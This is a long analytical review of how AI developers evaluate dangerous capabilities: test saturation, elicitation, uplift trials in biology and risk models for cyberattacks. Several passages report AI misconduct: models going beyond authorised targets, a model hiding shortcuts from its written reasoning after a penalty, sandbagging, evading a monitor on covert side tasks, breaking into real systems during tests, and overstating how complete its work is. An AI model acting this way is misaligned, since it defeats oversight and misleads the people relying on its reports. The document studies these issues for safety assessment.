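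OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a new behavioural test, prompted by the Hugging Face hack, of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 0%. If Astra had the same tendency as Sol, the chance of seeing no violations in 20 independent runs would be about two in a million, so even a small test would be convincing evidence of improvement. But 20 runs without a violation would still be consistent with a true rate of up to 14%, which is high for a system that people use millions of times.

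Allowing retries also raises a model's measured success rate. A model that solves a problem on 20% of single attempts will solve it at least once in five attempts 67% of the time. Which figure better measures the danger depends on the attacker's task. Someone attacking software can often try again at once and see whether it worked, whereas a laboratory experiment may take weeks, and if it fails, the experimenter may not know why.

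Developers can deal with some of this uncertainty by assuming that a model has dangerous capabilities. Anthropic says it is difficult to be fully confident that a model has CB-1 capabilities, and it treats its models as if they do. This is sensible because a missed ability at that level then does less damage. The assumption doesn't help with CB-2, where Anthropic's conclusion still depends on what the model failed to do, though Anthropic has still extended some extra biology safeguards to Mythos 5.1.

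### Tests that measure something else

A test may not measure what its name suggests. Anthropic plans to stop using the DNA-order test because it increasingly doubts that good scores mean the designs would work. The automatic grader may reject valid approaches and accept some that would fail biologically. So the result of 1 in 10 is poor evidence of inability, and even 10 out of 10 would have been poor evidence of danger.

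A smaller problem with the virology questions is that a gap of three or four points between models on such a test may come from the software that runs it. Anthropic recently updated that software, though the questions measure the same thing in both versions. Under the old version, Claude Opus 5, another of Anthropic's models, scored 0.59 and Mythos 5 scored 0.56. Under the new version, Opus 5 scores 0.55 and Mythos 5 scores 0.59. Anthropic doesn't regard the differences as meaningful, and it is probably right, since all four scores are far above the experts' 0.221.

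Training can also make a score misleading. METR tested Mythos 5.1 on a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and found that it performed markedly better than other public Claude models. METR thought it plausible that developers had optimised the models' training for similar tasks. If so, the skill would still be real, but it would be a worse guide to how the model handles unfamiliar research. Mythos 5.1 performed below expert level on the two tests that required the most judgement.

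A helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 ran simulated influence campaigns and scored in the range Anthropic associates with its higher threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the targets were simulated people and the test seemed too easy for current models. Both reasons are fair, but a company should be as willing to set aside a test when its model scores low as when it scores high, and readers can't tell whether Anthropic would be.

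Anthropic generally responds to doubts about validity by combining several kinds of evidence. Dyno's sequences are unpublished, so the model can't have memorised the answers, and experts can notice failures that an automatic grader would miss. But expert ratings also vary a good deal. Of three chemistry experts who rated Mythos 5.1, two gave it a 3, meaning comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and one gave it a 0. With so few raters, replacing one could change the result more than testing a new model would.

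### Tests that models have outgrown

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it can no longer distinguish between them. This now happens within months. ExploitBench dates from May 2026, and by September GPT-6 Astra had scored 100% on it. By then the model had also scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test.

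Saturated tests can show that a model has reached some level of ability, but not how far it has gone beyond that level. A developer needs to know this to judge whether the model has reached the next threshold. Anthropic has stopped running its older automated tests of AI research because recent models beat the best human results on many of them. It acknowledges that this saturation is one reason it is less confident than before that the risk from automated research is low.

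One remedy is to change what the test measures. On the RNA problem, Anthropic found that the median quality of a model's designs distinguished better between recent models than the quality of its best design, so it now reports both. It kept its thresholds for notable performance on the original measures, which lets readers compare the new model with older ones and with human participants.

Another approach is to pool many benchmarks into one index. On Anthropic's index, Mythos 5.1 scored 162.0 (95% interval 158.2 to 169.0) and Mythos 5 scored 159.5 (156.3 to 165.5). The intervals overlap so much that the index hardly separates the two models. It is better for following a trend over several years, which is how Anthropic mainly uses it.

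Anthropic relies most on its own experience of working with Mythos 5.1, which it says doesn't seem close to replacing its researchers, especially senior ones. It also reports, without citing specific cases, that the model often states guesses as facts and exaggerates how complete its work is. METR reached a similar view after 10 business days with the model and an interview with an Anthropic researcher. Everyday use is more realistic than any benchmark, but it is much harder for an outsider to repeat. As tests with clear scores saturate, the assessment depends more on the impressions of the developer's employees.

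### Getting the best out of a model

Weak elicitation, or failing to draw out a model's full abilities during testing, makes the model look safer than it is. In its *2025 pilot risk report* (2025), Anthropic warned that it lacked "high confidence" in its elicitation of deceptive abilities. One difficulty is that results can depend on the test settings. In 2026 results from LinuxArena, a test in which a model tries to complete a hidden side task without a monitoring model noticing, Mythos 5.1 succeeded 13.9% of the time when it reasoned in writing before acting and 22% when that feature was off. A tester who tried only the first setting would have underestimated the model's success rate by more than a third.

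Results also depend on the time and examples a model is given. In a second version of the RNA test, Anthropic gave its models 24 hours for running tools, twice as many tokens and eight graded reports from an older model's attempts. Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure. An attacker could do something similar by saving earlier attempts and giving the model the best ones.

For the judgement on CB-2, the version of the model tested is a bigger concern. The experts generally used the earlier helpful-only version, and Anthropic suspects it has somewhat worse scientific judgement than the final one. The main evidence that the model is not too dangerous therefore comes partly from a version that may be less capable than the one on sale. Anthropic says it readily sees the same kinds of weakness in the final model, but accepts that the difference modestly reduces its confidence.

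It also reports that better prompts and tools fixed some of the failures, but the lack of new ideas persisted despite sustained effort. Even experienced researchers find it hard to get the most out of a model, so attackers would presumably struggle too. That argument is strong on the day of release but weakens afterwards, because attackers have months to experiment, they can share what works, and only one group needs to succeed. Mowshowitz expects that somebody will eventually find a way around the models' typical failures, and doubts that these tests will give advance warning.

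Testers can separate a model's capabilities from its safeguards by testing it with different levels of safeguards. For its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio, which studies biological risks, tested OpenAI's model with full safeguards, with its external filters off, and with no biological safeguards. It found no distinct jump in biological capability. But with the filters off, an early version rarely refused requests in a test about evading DNA screening. Testing only the model with full safeguards would have missed this problem, because it refused throughout. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request.

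### Models that recognise a test

Capability evaluations assume that a model behaves in a test as it would elsewhere. A model that recognises a test might behave better than usual or deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Developers now examine this possibility in their reports. In its assessment of weapons risks, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on "metagaming", which roughly means reasoning about how a test or the model's training works instead of about the task.

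The calculation for failed attempts would be unreliable if the model recognised the test and held back. If a model failed 60 times but held back in 50 of those attempts, only the other 10 would be informative, and the upper limit on its true success rate would rise from 4.9% to about 26%. Testers wouldn't know to make this correction unless they could tell which 50 attempts to exclude.

The most convenient way to tell is to read the model's reasoning, the text it writes while working towards an answer. A model may write that a scenario looks artificial, or that it intends to take a shortcut. Google's report includes an accident that shows how this evidence can deteriorate. During a small training run, which wasn't part of any released model, a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts also fell on what the model wrote in its reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the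 results:

- signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%;
- words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in its reasoning;
- the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Suppose there were 100 shortcuts at the start and, in line with the first figure, 126 at the end. The number mentioned in the model's written reasoning would have fallen from about 89 to 80, while the number left out would have risen from 11 to 46. Someone who relied on the written reasoning would have seen a modest improvement, or a large one if they only searched for telltale words, even though the model was taking more shortcuts.

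In a comparable run where the penalty couldn't reach the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. The penalty is therefore the likely cause, although one small run can't establish how large the effect would be in a leading model. The accident concerned shortcuts rather than the recognition of tests, but the same thing could plausibly happen if a developer penalised a model for writing "this looks like a test". *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the accident as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

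Some models can also control their reasoning when asked to. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at this, and that nobody knew this when Google released the model because the test for it didn't exist yet. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 is among its best models at controlling its reasoning and at completing covert tasks undetected, and treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

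Anthropic's monitoring of the model in everyday internal use found no sandbagging. A model is less likely to identify real work as a test, but the monitoring could still miss well-hidden sandbagging. Developers therefore look for evidence that doesn't depend on what the model writes. Anthropic analyses the model's internal activity, and OpenAI simulates deployment using records of its own staff's coding work, which should be harder to distinguish from real use. Together these methods make undetected large-scale sandbagging less likely, but neither can prove that a model never sandbags.

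A model can also mistake a real situation for a test. After models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low".

### Reporting standards

Readers can judge most of these weaknesses only if the developer reports the details. For example, they need the number of attempts to interpret a score of zero, and a human result for comparison to interpret a high score. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) sets out a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests. It builds on an earlier checklist by co-author Righetti and was revised after comments from specialists in transparency, test design and misuse. A report gets one point for each criterion it satisfies, half a point for each it partly satisfies and none for the rest.

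*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applies the STREAM standard to three developers' reports from spring 2025. All three came out before STREAM, so any gaps reflect reporting practice at the time rather than broken commitments. The comparison is also meant to find criteria that developers may struggle to meet, which could inform later versions of the standard.

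More recent reports are detailed in places. For the RNA problem, Anthropic gives the number of attempts, the tools, the time and token limits, the human comparison and the scores it treats as notable. A competent outsider would know how to repeat the test but would need Dyno's unpublished sequences to do it. The system card gives less detail on the older virology tests and refers readers to previous cards. The public version of Anthropic's risk report omits many of the internal measures behind the company's conclusion on AI research. METR also drew on an additional source that it couldn't disclose.

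OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) groups its biological tests by whether they inform the High or Critical threshold and separates out those that are only informational, so readers can see which results bear on which rating. Other developers could copy this approach. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated the model Critical for cybersecurity and High for both biology and AI self-improvement. Once a company has rated a model Critical, outsiders have more reason to examine its safeguards and less reason to worry that its tests missed something.

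If people add up STREAM's points, a report could score well overall and still leave out the one detail that determines what a result means. Good reporting can't fix a bad test either, though it helps readers recognise one, as Anthropic's openness about the DNA-order test does. STREAM's first version also doesn't cover cyber offence, loss of control or manipulation, three of the four risks that the Code of Practice requires companies to assess. In cybersecurity, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) found that developers disclosed different things. For example, one gave the model's tools and baseline scores, while another described how it had modelled threats and built its challenges, so readers can learn something from each but can't compare the two models.

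## Uplift studies: whether a model helps people do harm

A model can score far above experts on a biology test and still add little to what people could do without it. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open-weight model, which anyone can download, that scored 52% on a test of practical virology on which experts average 21%. The company notes that the test doesn't directly measure how much the model would improve laboratory work. A user may ask the wrong question, miss a mistake in the answer or lack the manual skill to act on it. The answer may also be easy to find online, which wouldn't lower the model's score. Turner (2026), in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, announces a review largely about the gap between what biosecurity evaluations measure and an estimate of real-world risk.

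Uplift is how much better people do a task with a model than with other resources, usually the internet. Measuring it helps show whether an attacker would have failed without the model. This is the attribution step of a risk claim, which capability evaluations leave out.

### How an uplift trial works

Researchers recruit people who resemble the attackers they worry about and randomly assign them to two groups. One group gets the model, usually along with the internet. The control group gets the same task, time and equipment but no model. Because researchers can't ask volunteers to make a weapon, the task is a harmless stand-in that needs similar skills.

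Before the trial, the researchers name a primary outcome, the one result on which the main conclusion will rest. Otherwise they could measure 20 things and report whichever came out best. If the outcome is success or failure, the simplest summary is:

uplift ratio = success rate with the model / success rate in the control group

A ratio of 1 means the model made no difference. The ratio is 2 whether success rises from 1% to 2% or from 40% to 80%, so readers also need both success rates.

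### 153 novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports what was then the largest laboratory trial of this kind. Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran it in Massachusetts from June to August 2025. The 153 participants had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, and four in five were undergraduates. Active Site randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet only.

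All participants first had four hours of training in how to use language models. They then had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete five tasks. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no technical instruction, so they had to work out which methods and materials to use. The companies' filters for dangerous requests were off, so the trial tested how much the models helped, not how well their safeguards worked. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

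The primary outcome was completing all three "core" tasks, which together stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial used a harmless virus that can't replicate on its own.

| Task | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
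| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| **All three core tasks** | **5.2%** | **6.6%** |

Only nine people completed all three core tasks, four with models and five without. The uplift ratio was 0.79 and the P value 0.759. If models made no difference, chance alone would give model users at least four of the nine completions about 76% of the time, which doesn't mean there is a 76% probability that models don't help.

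People with models did better on four of the five tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The difference in growing cells came closest to significance (P = 0.059), and the model group succeeded at this task about six days sooner on average. Among people who attended nearly every session, the difference in growing cells was significant, with 80% of the model group succeeding compared with 63% of the group without models. But Hong and colleagues tested four tasks in two overlapping sets of participants, so one significant result could easily be due to chance.

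The researchers also broke the four main tasks into 22 steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate than the control group on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because the same people carry over from one step to the next. Anyone who starts a task late or gives up early also lowers the count at every later step.

### Why this is weak evidence of no effect

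There were only nine completions in all, and two more in the model group would have raised the uplift ratio from 0.79 to 1.18, reversing the direction of the result. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting the completion rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it.

Suppose that models really did double the rate, from 6.6% to 13.2%. With about 76 people in each group, the standard error of the difference is:

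√(0.066 × 0.934 / 76 + 0.132 × 0.868 / 76) ≈ 0.048

The chance that the trial would detect the doubling, known as its power, is then approximately:

Φ(0.066 / 0.048 − 1.96) ≈ Φ(−0.59) ≈ 0.28

Here Φ(*z*) is the share of a normal distribution (bell curve) that lies below *z*, and 1.96 is the usual cut-off for significance. A trial of this size would therefore miss a true doubling about 72% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would require about 320 people in each group.

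Hong and colleagues get 36% from a similar calculation for a doubling of the odds, a slightly smaller effect (from 6.6% to 12.4%). Their figure is probably higher because they tested only for improvement, which requires weaker evidence. They had planned for completion rates of 19% without models and 40% with them, and outside forecasters had also expected too many completions. The tasks were much harder for beginners than pilot tests had suggested.

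The trial rules out an effect as large as the one its designers planned for. If 40% of people could complete the core tasks with mid-2025 models, the trial's result of only four completions among 77 participants would be practically impossible. The result is still consistent with the models hindering people somewhat, helping them substantially, or anything in between.

Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% probability that the true figure is between 0.74 and 2.62. This is the best single estimate from the trial, but they pooled the tasks because so few people had finished, so it is more a hypothesis for the next trial to test than a confirmed finding.

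### Computer-based tasks and a pilot at Los Alamos

The effect was much larger on computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a study by the data company Scale AI and SecureBio in which 57 novices worked on eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. After statistical adjustment, accuracy was about 5% with the internet only and over 17% with models. On a test about human pathogens, novices with models averaged 41%, compared with 10% for the control group and 31% for experts who had the internet but no models.

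The study's abstract says that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate, and a later review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), repeats the claim. But 4.16 is an odds ratio, which compares novices' odds of giving a right answer rather than a wrong one, with and without models. The uplift ratio is about 3.5, which is still large.

Models didn't help on one of the eight sets, a long virology problem. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the key scientific paper for this set, and they suspect that people therefore had to read the paper rather than search for sources. If so, some of the uplift on other problems may have come from finding the right source quickly. But the researchers had also accidentally left out part of the instructions for this set, and models sometimes refused to help with it, so it is a poor test of that explanation.

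The study's result is less robust than the confidence interval for its odds ratio (2.63 to 6.87) might suggest. Ten people without a science background did most of the short-answer work, alternating between working with and without models. The other 47 typically did one long task each. Two of the tests were public, and a few participants found some of their questions online. These limitations are unlikely to explain a threefold difference, but the exact size of the effect may not apply to other people.

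*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a much smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the US. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to get bacteria to make a harmless protein. Three of the five who had OpenAI's o1 model succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the model's favour about a quarter of the time.

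After a second attempt, four of five with the model had succeeded. The paper gives a total of three for the control group, but the successes it describes add up to two. Staff also helped anyone who got stuck, which would narrow any gap between the groups.

The pilot is more useful for what the researchers observed. In early sessions, a version of ChatGPT that worked with video and speech kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that didn't have one. The text model used later didn't have this problem, but its long answers slowed volunteers down.

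Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that such studies should prioritise detailed observation over statistical significance, and should use tasks that almost nobody in the control group can finish. Observation is the better way to learn how models help or mislead people, but regulators can't use it to measure how much a model lowers the barrier to doing harm. The advice about difficult tasks is right only for very large effects. If no one succeeds without the model and 40% succeed with it, 20 people in each group would almost certainly be enough to detect the difference. If the model only doubles a success rate of a few per cent, a difficult task produces too few successes to compare, as happened to Active Site.

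### Developers' own trials in 2026

Developers mostly test written plans, which are quicker and safer to study than laboratory work. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest such trial, by Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights. 527 non-experts wrote plans for a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack. One group had an unreleased frontier model from the start, a second had only a search engine, and a third wrote a plan without the model, then revised it with the model's help. Experts scored the plans without knowing which group had written them.

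The researchers defined "material" uplift in advance. The model had to improve at least one score by a statistically significant amount, and by at least 10% of the scale, both for people starting from scratch and for people revising a plan. Only the radiological plans met this standard, and the biological plans showed the least uplift. After Amazon retrained the model and updated its filters, a repeat of the test found no material uplift.

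In the trial, experts separately rated the model's instruction on chemical weapons as expert level in 69% of cases, yet the chemical plans showed no material uplift. The quality of a model's answers is therefore not a reliable measure of uplift. Because the trial's standard was strict, "no material uplift" also doesn't rule out some uplift. A real improvement worth 8% of the scale would not meet the standard, and with 35 to 49 people in each group, a larger one might not either.

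Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview includes two uplift trials, one on a virology protocol and one on a catastrophic biological scenario. *Section 2*, a third-party summary of the card, reports that protocols written with Mythos Preview had 4.3 critical failures on average, compared with 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for the older Opus 4.5. Nobody produced a complete protocol, and in the other trial no plan was both highly uplifted and likely to succeed. Since people did worse with Opus 4.6 than with its predecessor, differences of about one failure may well be noise. The improvement with Mythos Preview is larger, but it is hard to say how much larger than noise without the number of participants and the spread of their scores.

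In a trial published in November 2026, Reflection AI had 20 people plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus, with help from either Beam or Kimi K3, an open-weight model that was already available. The Kimi K3 group was an unusual control, chosen to measure what releasing Beam would add to what anyone could already download. That is a reasonable comparison for a release decision, but if every developer uses the last model as its baseline, the danger can grow a great deal without any single release appearing to cause it. Five successive models, each with an uplift ratio of 1.2 over the one before, would have a combined ratio of about 2.5.

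The trial was also very small. If the company split the participants evenly, the two groups' average scores would have to differ by about 1.3 standard deviations for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Reflection AI acknowledges that the result isn't statistically significant and that the trial covered one pathogen and no laboratory work. It used the result as one input in rating Beam's biological risk "Limited".

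### Why the findings differ

Differences in the tasks are a better explanation for the gap between the two main novice studies than newer models, because Active Site and Zhang and colleagues gave people largely the same models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. A model can often answer a written question outright. On most of the written tests, the best model working alone did better than novices who had its help, so someone who copied its answers would have got most of the benefit.

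In the laboratory, people had to carry out the advice themselves, and some skills are easier to learn by watching. Both groups in the Active Site trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. People who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. In the model group, 40% never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model diagnose what went wrong.

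*Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues, 2026), a reanalysis by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, casts doubt on the idea that hands-on skill is the barrier and that better models won't remove it. The reanalysis covers the DNA task, the only one on which the model group did worse. Before any laboratory work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied set, a problem a computer can solve.

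By their last attempt, only 29 people in the model group had a combination and a method that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. The original analysis counted 56 people in this group as having chosen correctly, but many had requested several pieces, including wrong ones, and their notebooks showed that they then used the wrong ones. Much of the failure therefore began with a wrong choice that a better model could have prevented. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and handle badly written questions much better.

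Of the 77 people in the model group, 60 got as far as requesting materials. If all 60 had chosen correctly and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task. That is 32% of the group, compared with 18% of the internet group. This estimate is rough, and the real figure would probably be lower, because people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the lab. Still, the trial's result is a poor guide to what novices could do with a model from late 2026.

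Models don't always provide uplift on written tasks either, as the biological plans in the Amazon trial show. This may be because an attack plan has many stages and experts can mark it down for a weakness in any of them, whereas a test question has a right answer that the model may know. But the model and the scoring also differed from those in the Scale AI study, so comparing the two results can't show which difference was responsible.

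A longer trial may raise or lower the measured uplift. On most of the computer-based tests, people with models improved as they worked while the control group hardly did, so a short test would have understated the uplift. In the laboratory, participants had about 156 hours and unlimited attempts, so the control group had a chance to catch up by trial and error. Under those conditions, a model that only saves time would have little effect on how many people eventually succeed. But for the hardest tasks, eight weeks was too short for most people in either group. With more time, the model group's lead on intermediate steps might have turned into more completed tasks.

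### Whether novices are the right people to test

A beginner who struggles to keep cells alive is unlikely to carry out a biological attack, even with a chatbot's help. Critics of novice trials can argue that the people to worry about already have some training and lack only a few pieces of knowledge. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that users with basic university-level training may gain more than novices because they ask more precise questions and can tell when an answer is wrong. Experts from neighbouring fields could use a model to fill gaps in their knowledge, while specialists would mostly gain speed and help with troubleshooting.

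One reply is that novice trials test the kind of help that the companies' own policies cover. Anthropic's lower threshold for biological weapons, for example, concerns help for people with a basic technical education. Half of the Active Site participants were studying or had studied biological sciences, so the sample fits that description fairly well. There are also far more novices than virologists, so even a small increase in novices' chances of success could matter.

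Whether novices or trained people are the greater concern depends on their starting success rates as well as the uplift ratio. Suppose that a model raises novices' chance of success from 0.1% to 0.2%, and trained people's from 20% to 30%. The ratio is higher for novices (2 versus 1.5), but the model adds only one success per 1,000 attempts by novices, compared with 100 per 1,000 by trained people. Novices would be the greater concern only if they made over 100 times as many attempts as trained people.

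The limited evidence on trained people suggests that models help them, at least with written tasks. In Anthropic's virology trial for Mythos Preview, PhD-level biologists with a model averaged 0.64 out of 1, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet. By June 2026, Anthropic believed that its next model, Mythos 5, could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" if it had no safeguards. It still judged that Mythos 5 fell short of its higher threshold, which covers new kinds of weapon, but said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models.

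The objection is therefore right that a null result among beginners can't show that a model wouldn't help a trained biologist do harm. Novice trials are still useful, because a large effect among beginners would be alarming whatever experts can do. METR, which took part in the Active Site trial, calls for researchers to start piloting studies of experts now. It expects these to be considerably harder than novice trials, because teams of experts are difficult to recruit and success is difficult to define when the task is to invent something new.

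### Cost, delay and limits on publication

The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million. According to METR, leading biology benchmarks cost a comparable amount, roughly $0.4 million for one and $2.9 million for another. METR considers skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money, since the trial took four people more than a year. But a trial large enough to detect a doubling from 6.6% would need over 600 novices in a laboratory for eight weeks, which would take far more money and skilled staff.

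Companies usually have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Four new frontier models came out during the trial, and participants got access to two newly released ones before it ended. The paper appeared in February 2026, six months after the last session. METR proposes running large trials about twice a year to check whether companies' quicker tests of each model are a good guide to what people can do with it.

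This would work for a model that a company runs on its own computers, because the company can tighten the safeguards if a later trial finds a problem. It wouldn't work for an open-weight model like Beam, because the developer can't recall it after people download it. For such models, the trial has to happen before release, when there is the least time to run it.

Researchers also have to consider whether their results would help an attacker. An advisory board assessed the risks of publishing the Active Site trial before authorising it. One board member represented the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that helped pay for the trial. The funders had input into parts of the design but no authority over it. Hong and colleagues had also registered their primary outcome in advance, which limits how far anyone could have shaped the conclusion.

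Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that merely showing that novices can match experts might attract the wrong kind of attention. They still published the result, without operational details, because they thought hiding it would make safeguards harder to develop.

No one can safely test whether an attack plan would work, so the scores in the Amazon trial are experts' guesses, which outsiders can't check without seeing the plans. The laboratory trial is easier to check because a sample either met the standard or didn't. Anyone can recalculate its main result from four completions among 77 people and five among 76, but repeating the trial would require access to the same mid-2025 models with their filters off.

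## Risk models and forecasts of harms that have not happened

An uplift trial measures only one step on the way to a catastrophe. To estimate how much an AI model adds to the risk of an engineered epidemic, analysts also have to estimate how many people would try to cause one, how many of them would get the model's help despite its safeguards, and how likely a finished pathogen would be to spread. A risk model joins these steps together. In a simple form:

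added epidemics per year = attempts per year × *h* × (*m*<sub>1</sub> − *m*<sub>0</sub>) × *s*

Here *h* is the share of attackers who get the model's help, *m*<sub>1</sub> is their chance of making the pathogen with that help, *m*<sub>0</sub> is their chance without it, and *s* is the chance that a finished pathogen causes an epidemic. Suppose there are 10 attempts a year, half of the attackers get help, the help raises their chance of making the pathogen from 1% to 3%, and one finished pathogen in 10 causes an epidemic. The model then adds 10 × 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.01 epidemics a year, or one a century.

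Those inputs are invented, and real values are hard to find. Tests of safeguards give some idea of *h*, and uplift trials give some idea of the difference in brackets, though only for harmless stand-in tasks. Too few attacks have occurred to show how many people would try or how often they would succeed, so analysts ask experts. The equation also assumes that the model doesn't change the number of attempts, but more people might try if it made an attack look easier.

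### What the Code of Practice requires

Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, companies that sign the Code of Practice agree to write scenarios of how each systemic risk could lead to harm. They must then model the risk from those scenarios, using state-of-the-art methods and taking into account what they have learned from evaluations, past incidents, expert panels and other sources. Finally, they must estimate the probability and severity of the harm.

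The code lets a company give its estimate as a range of probabilities and a range of damage in euros, as a word such as "moderate" or "critical", or as a pairing such as "unlikely" with "high" impact. The verbal estimates are easier to defend than numbers because almost no outcome could prove them wrong.

To decide whether to release a model, companies define measurable risk tiers based on its capabilities. They may also use risk estimates in this decision, but they don't have to. They must leave a safety margin that allows for, among other things, the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". This requirement is sensible, but few assessments of catastrophic risk have a record of accuracy.

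One kind of forecast in the code should produce such a record fairly quickly. For each risk with tiers, companies estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain their assumptions. Since the AI Office receives the unredacted document, it can compare these estimates with what happens. A company that is repeatedly surprised by its own models should presumably have a wider safety margin.

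### A risk model for cyberattacks

Cyberattacks are common enough to provide some data for a quantitative risk model. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine, for scenarios that range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Each uses the same formula:

expected annual loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

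Their most detailed example concerns criminal groups of about 10 people who break into small and medium-sized companies through a flaw in internet-facing software, steal files, encrypt the originals and demand a ransom. These are some of their estimates for a world in which AI gives the criminals no real help:

| Input | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 1 | 10 | 40 |
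| Attempts per group per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
| Chance of getting in | 25% | 60% | 90% |
| Chance of running malicious code | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Chance of gaining higher access rights | 25% | 70% | 90% |
| Chance of spreading through the network | 50% | 65% | 80% |

Even the number of groups is the product of several guesses. Murray and colleagues start with about 700 criminals or gangs that use rented ransomware, and assume that some 200 are groups of the right size. They then assume that 40% of those groups attack companies of this size, that 40% of those attackers both steal and encrypt files, and that 29% of that subset break in by this route, which leaves about 10 groups. For attempts per group, they use 200, after three methods gave 150, 350 and 400.

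Multiplying the most likely values for all nine technical steps gives a success rate of about 6%. At that rate, ten groups making 200 attempts each per year would succeed about 130 times in total. Murray and colleagues assume that about 30% of successful attacks lead to a payment, or roughly four payments per group each year. But one of their three estimates of the number of attempts assumes that a group needs about 12 payments a year to keep going, so at least one of these inputs is probably wrong. Readers can find the mismatch because the inputs are public, which is a good reason to publish even rough numbers.

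To estimate the effect of AI, the researchers asked experts how each input would change if attackers had a model that could solve particular tasks from two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. They used a version of the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates separately, discuss them and then revise them. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they approached took part, and these nine covered only the scenario above. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five different experts, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

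With the best AI of October 2025, expected losses rose in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all for phishing. They were considerably higher still with an AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks. AI raised losses in some scenarios mainly by bringing in more attackers, and in others mainly by making attacks more successful or more damaging.

The sizes of these increases are much less reliable than their direction. In the one scenario that both humans and Claude assessed, the humans' estimates of the increase in total risk were larger than Claude's, some by more than a factor of ten. One human expert gave a figure that was a third of the no-AI baseline, apparently without noticing the baseline. The phishing finding is especially weak because neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people.

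Losses appeared to fall in two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The researchers attribute this partly to Claude's prediction that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly to a flaw in its estimates. Claude's ranges were often narrower than the baseline's, which removed some unlikely but very costly outcomes and lowered the average loss.

Other simplifications push the estimates up. The models assume that attackers can get around all of an AI's safeguards and that defenders don't improve their methods. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, which seems right. The setting in which AI solves every task may be more relevant now than it was in 2025, since GPT-6 Astra has scored 100% on a newer test of exploiting software flaws.

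### How uncertainty grows along the chain

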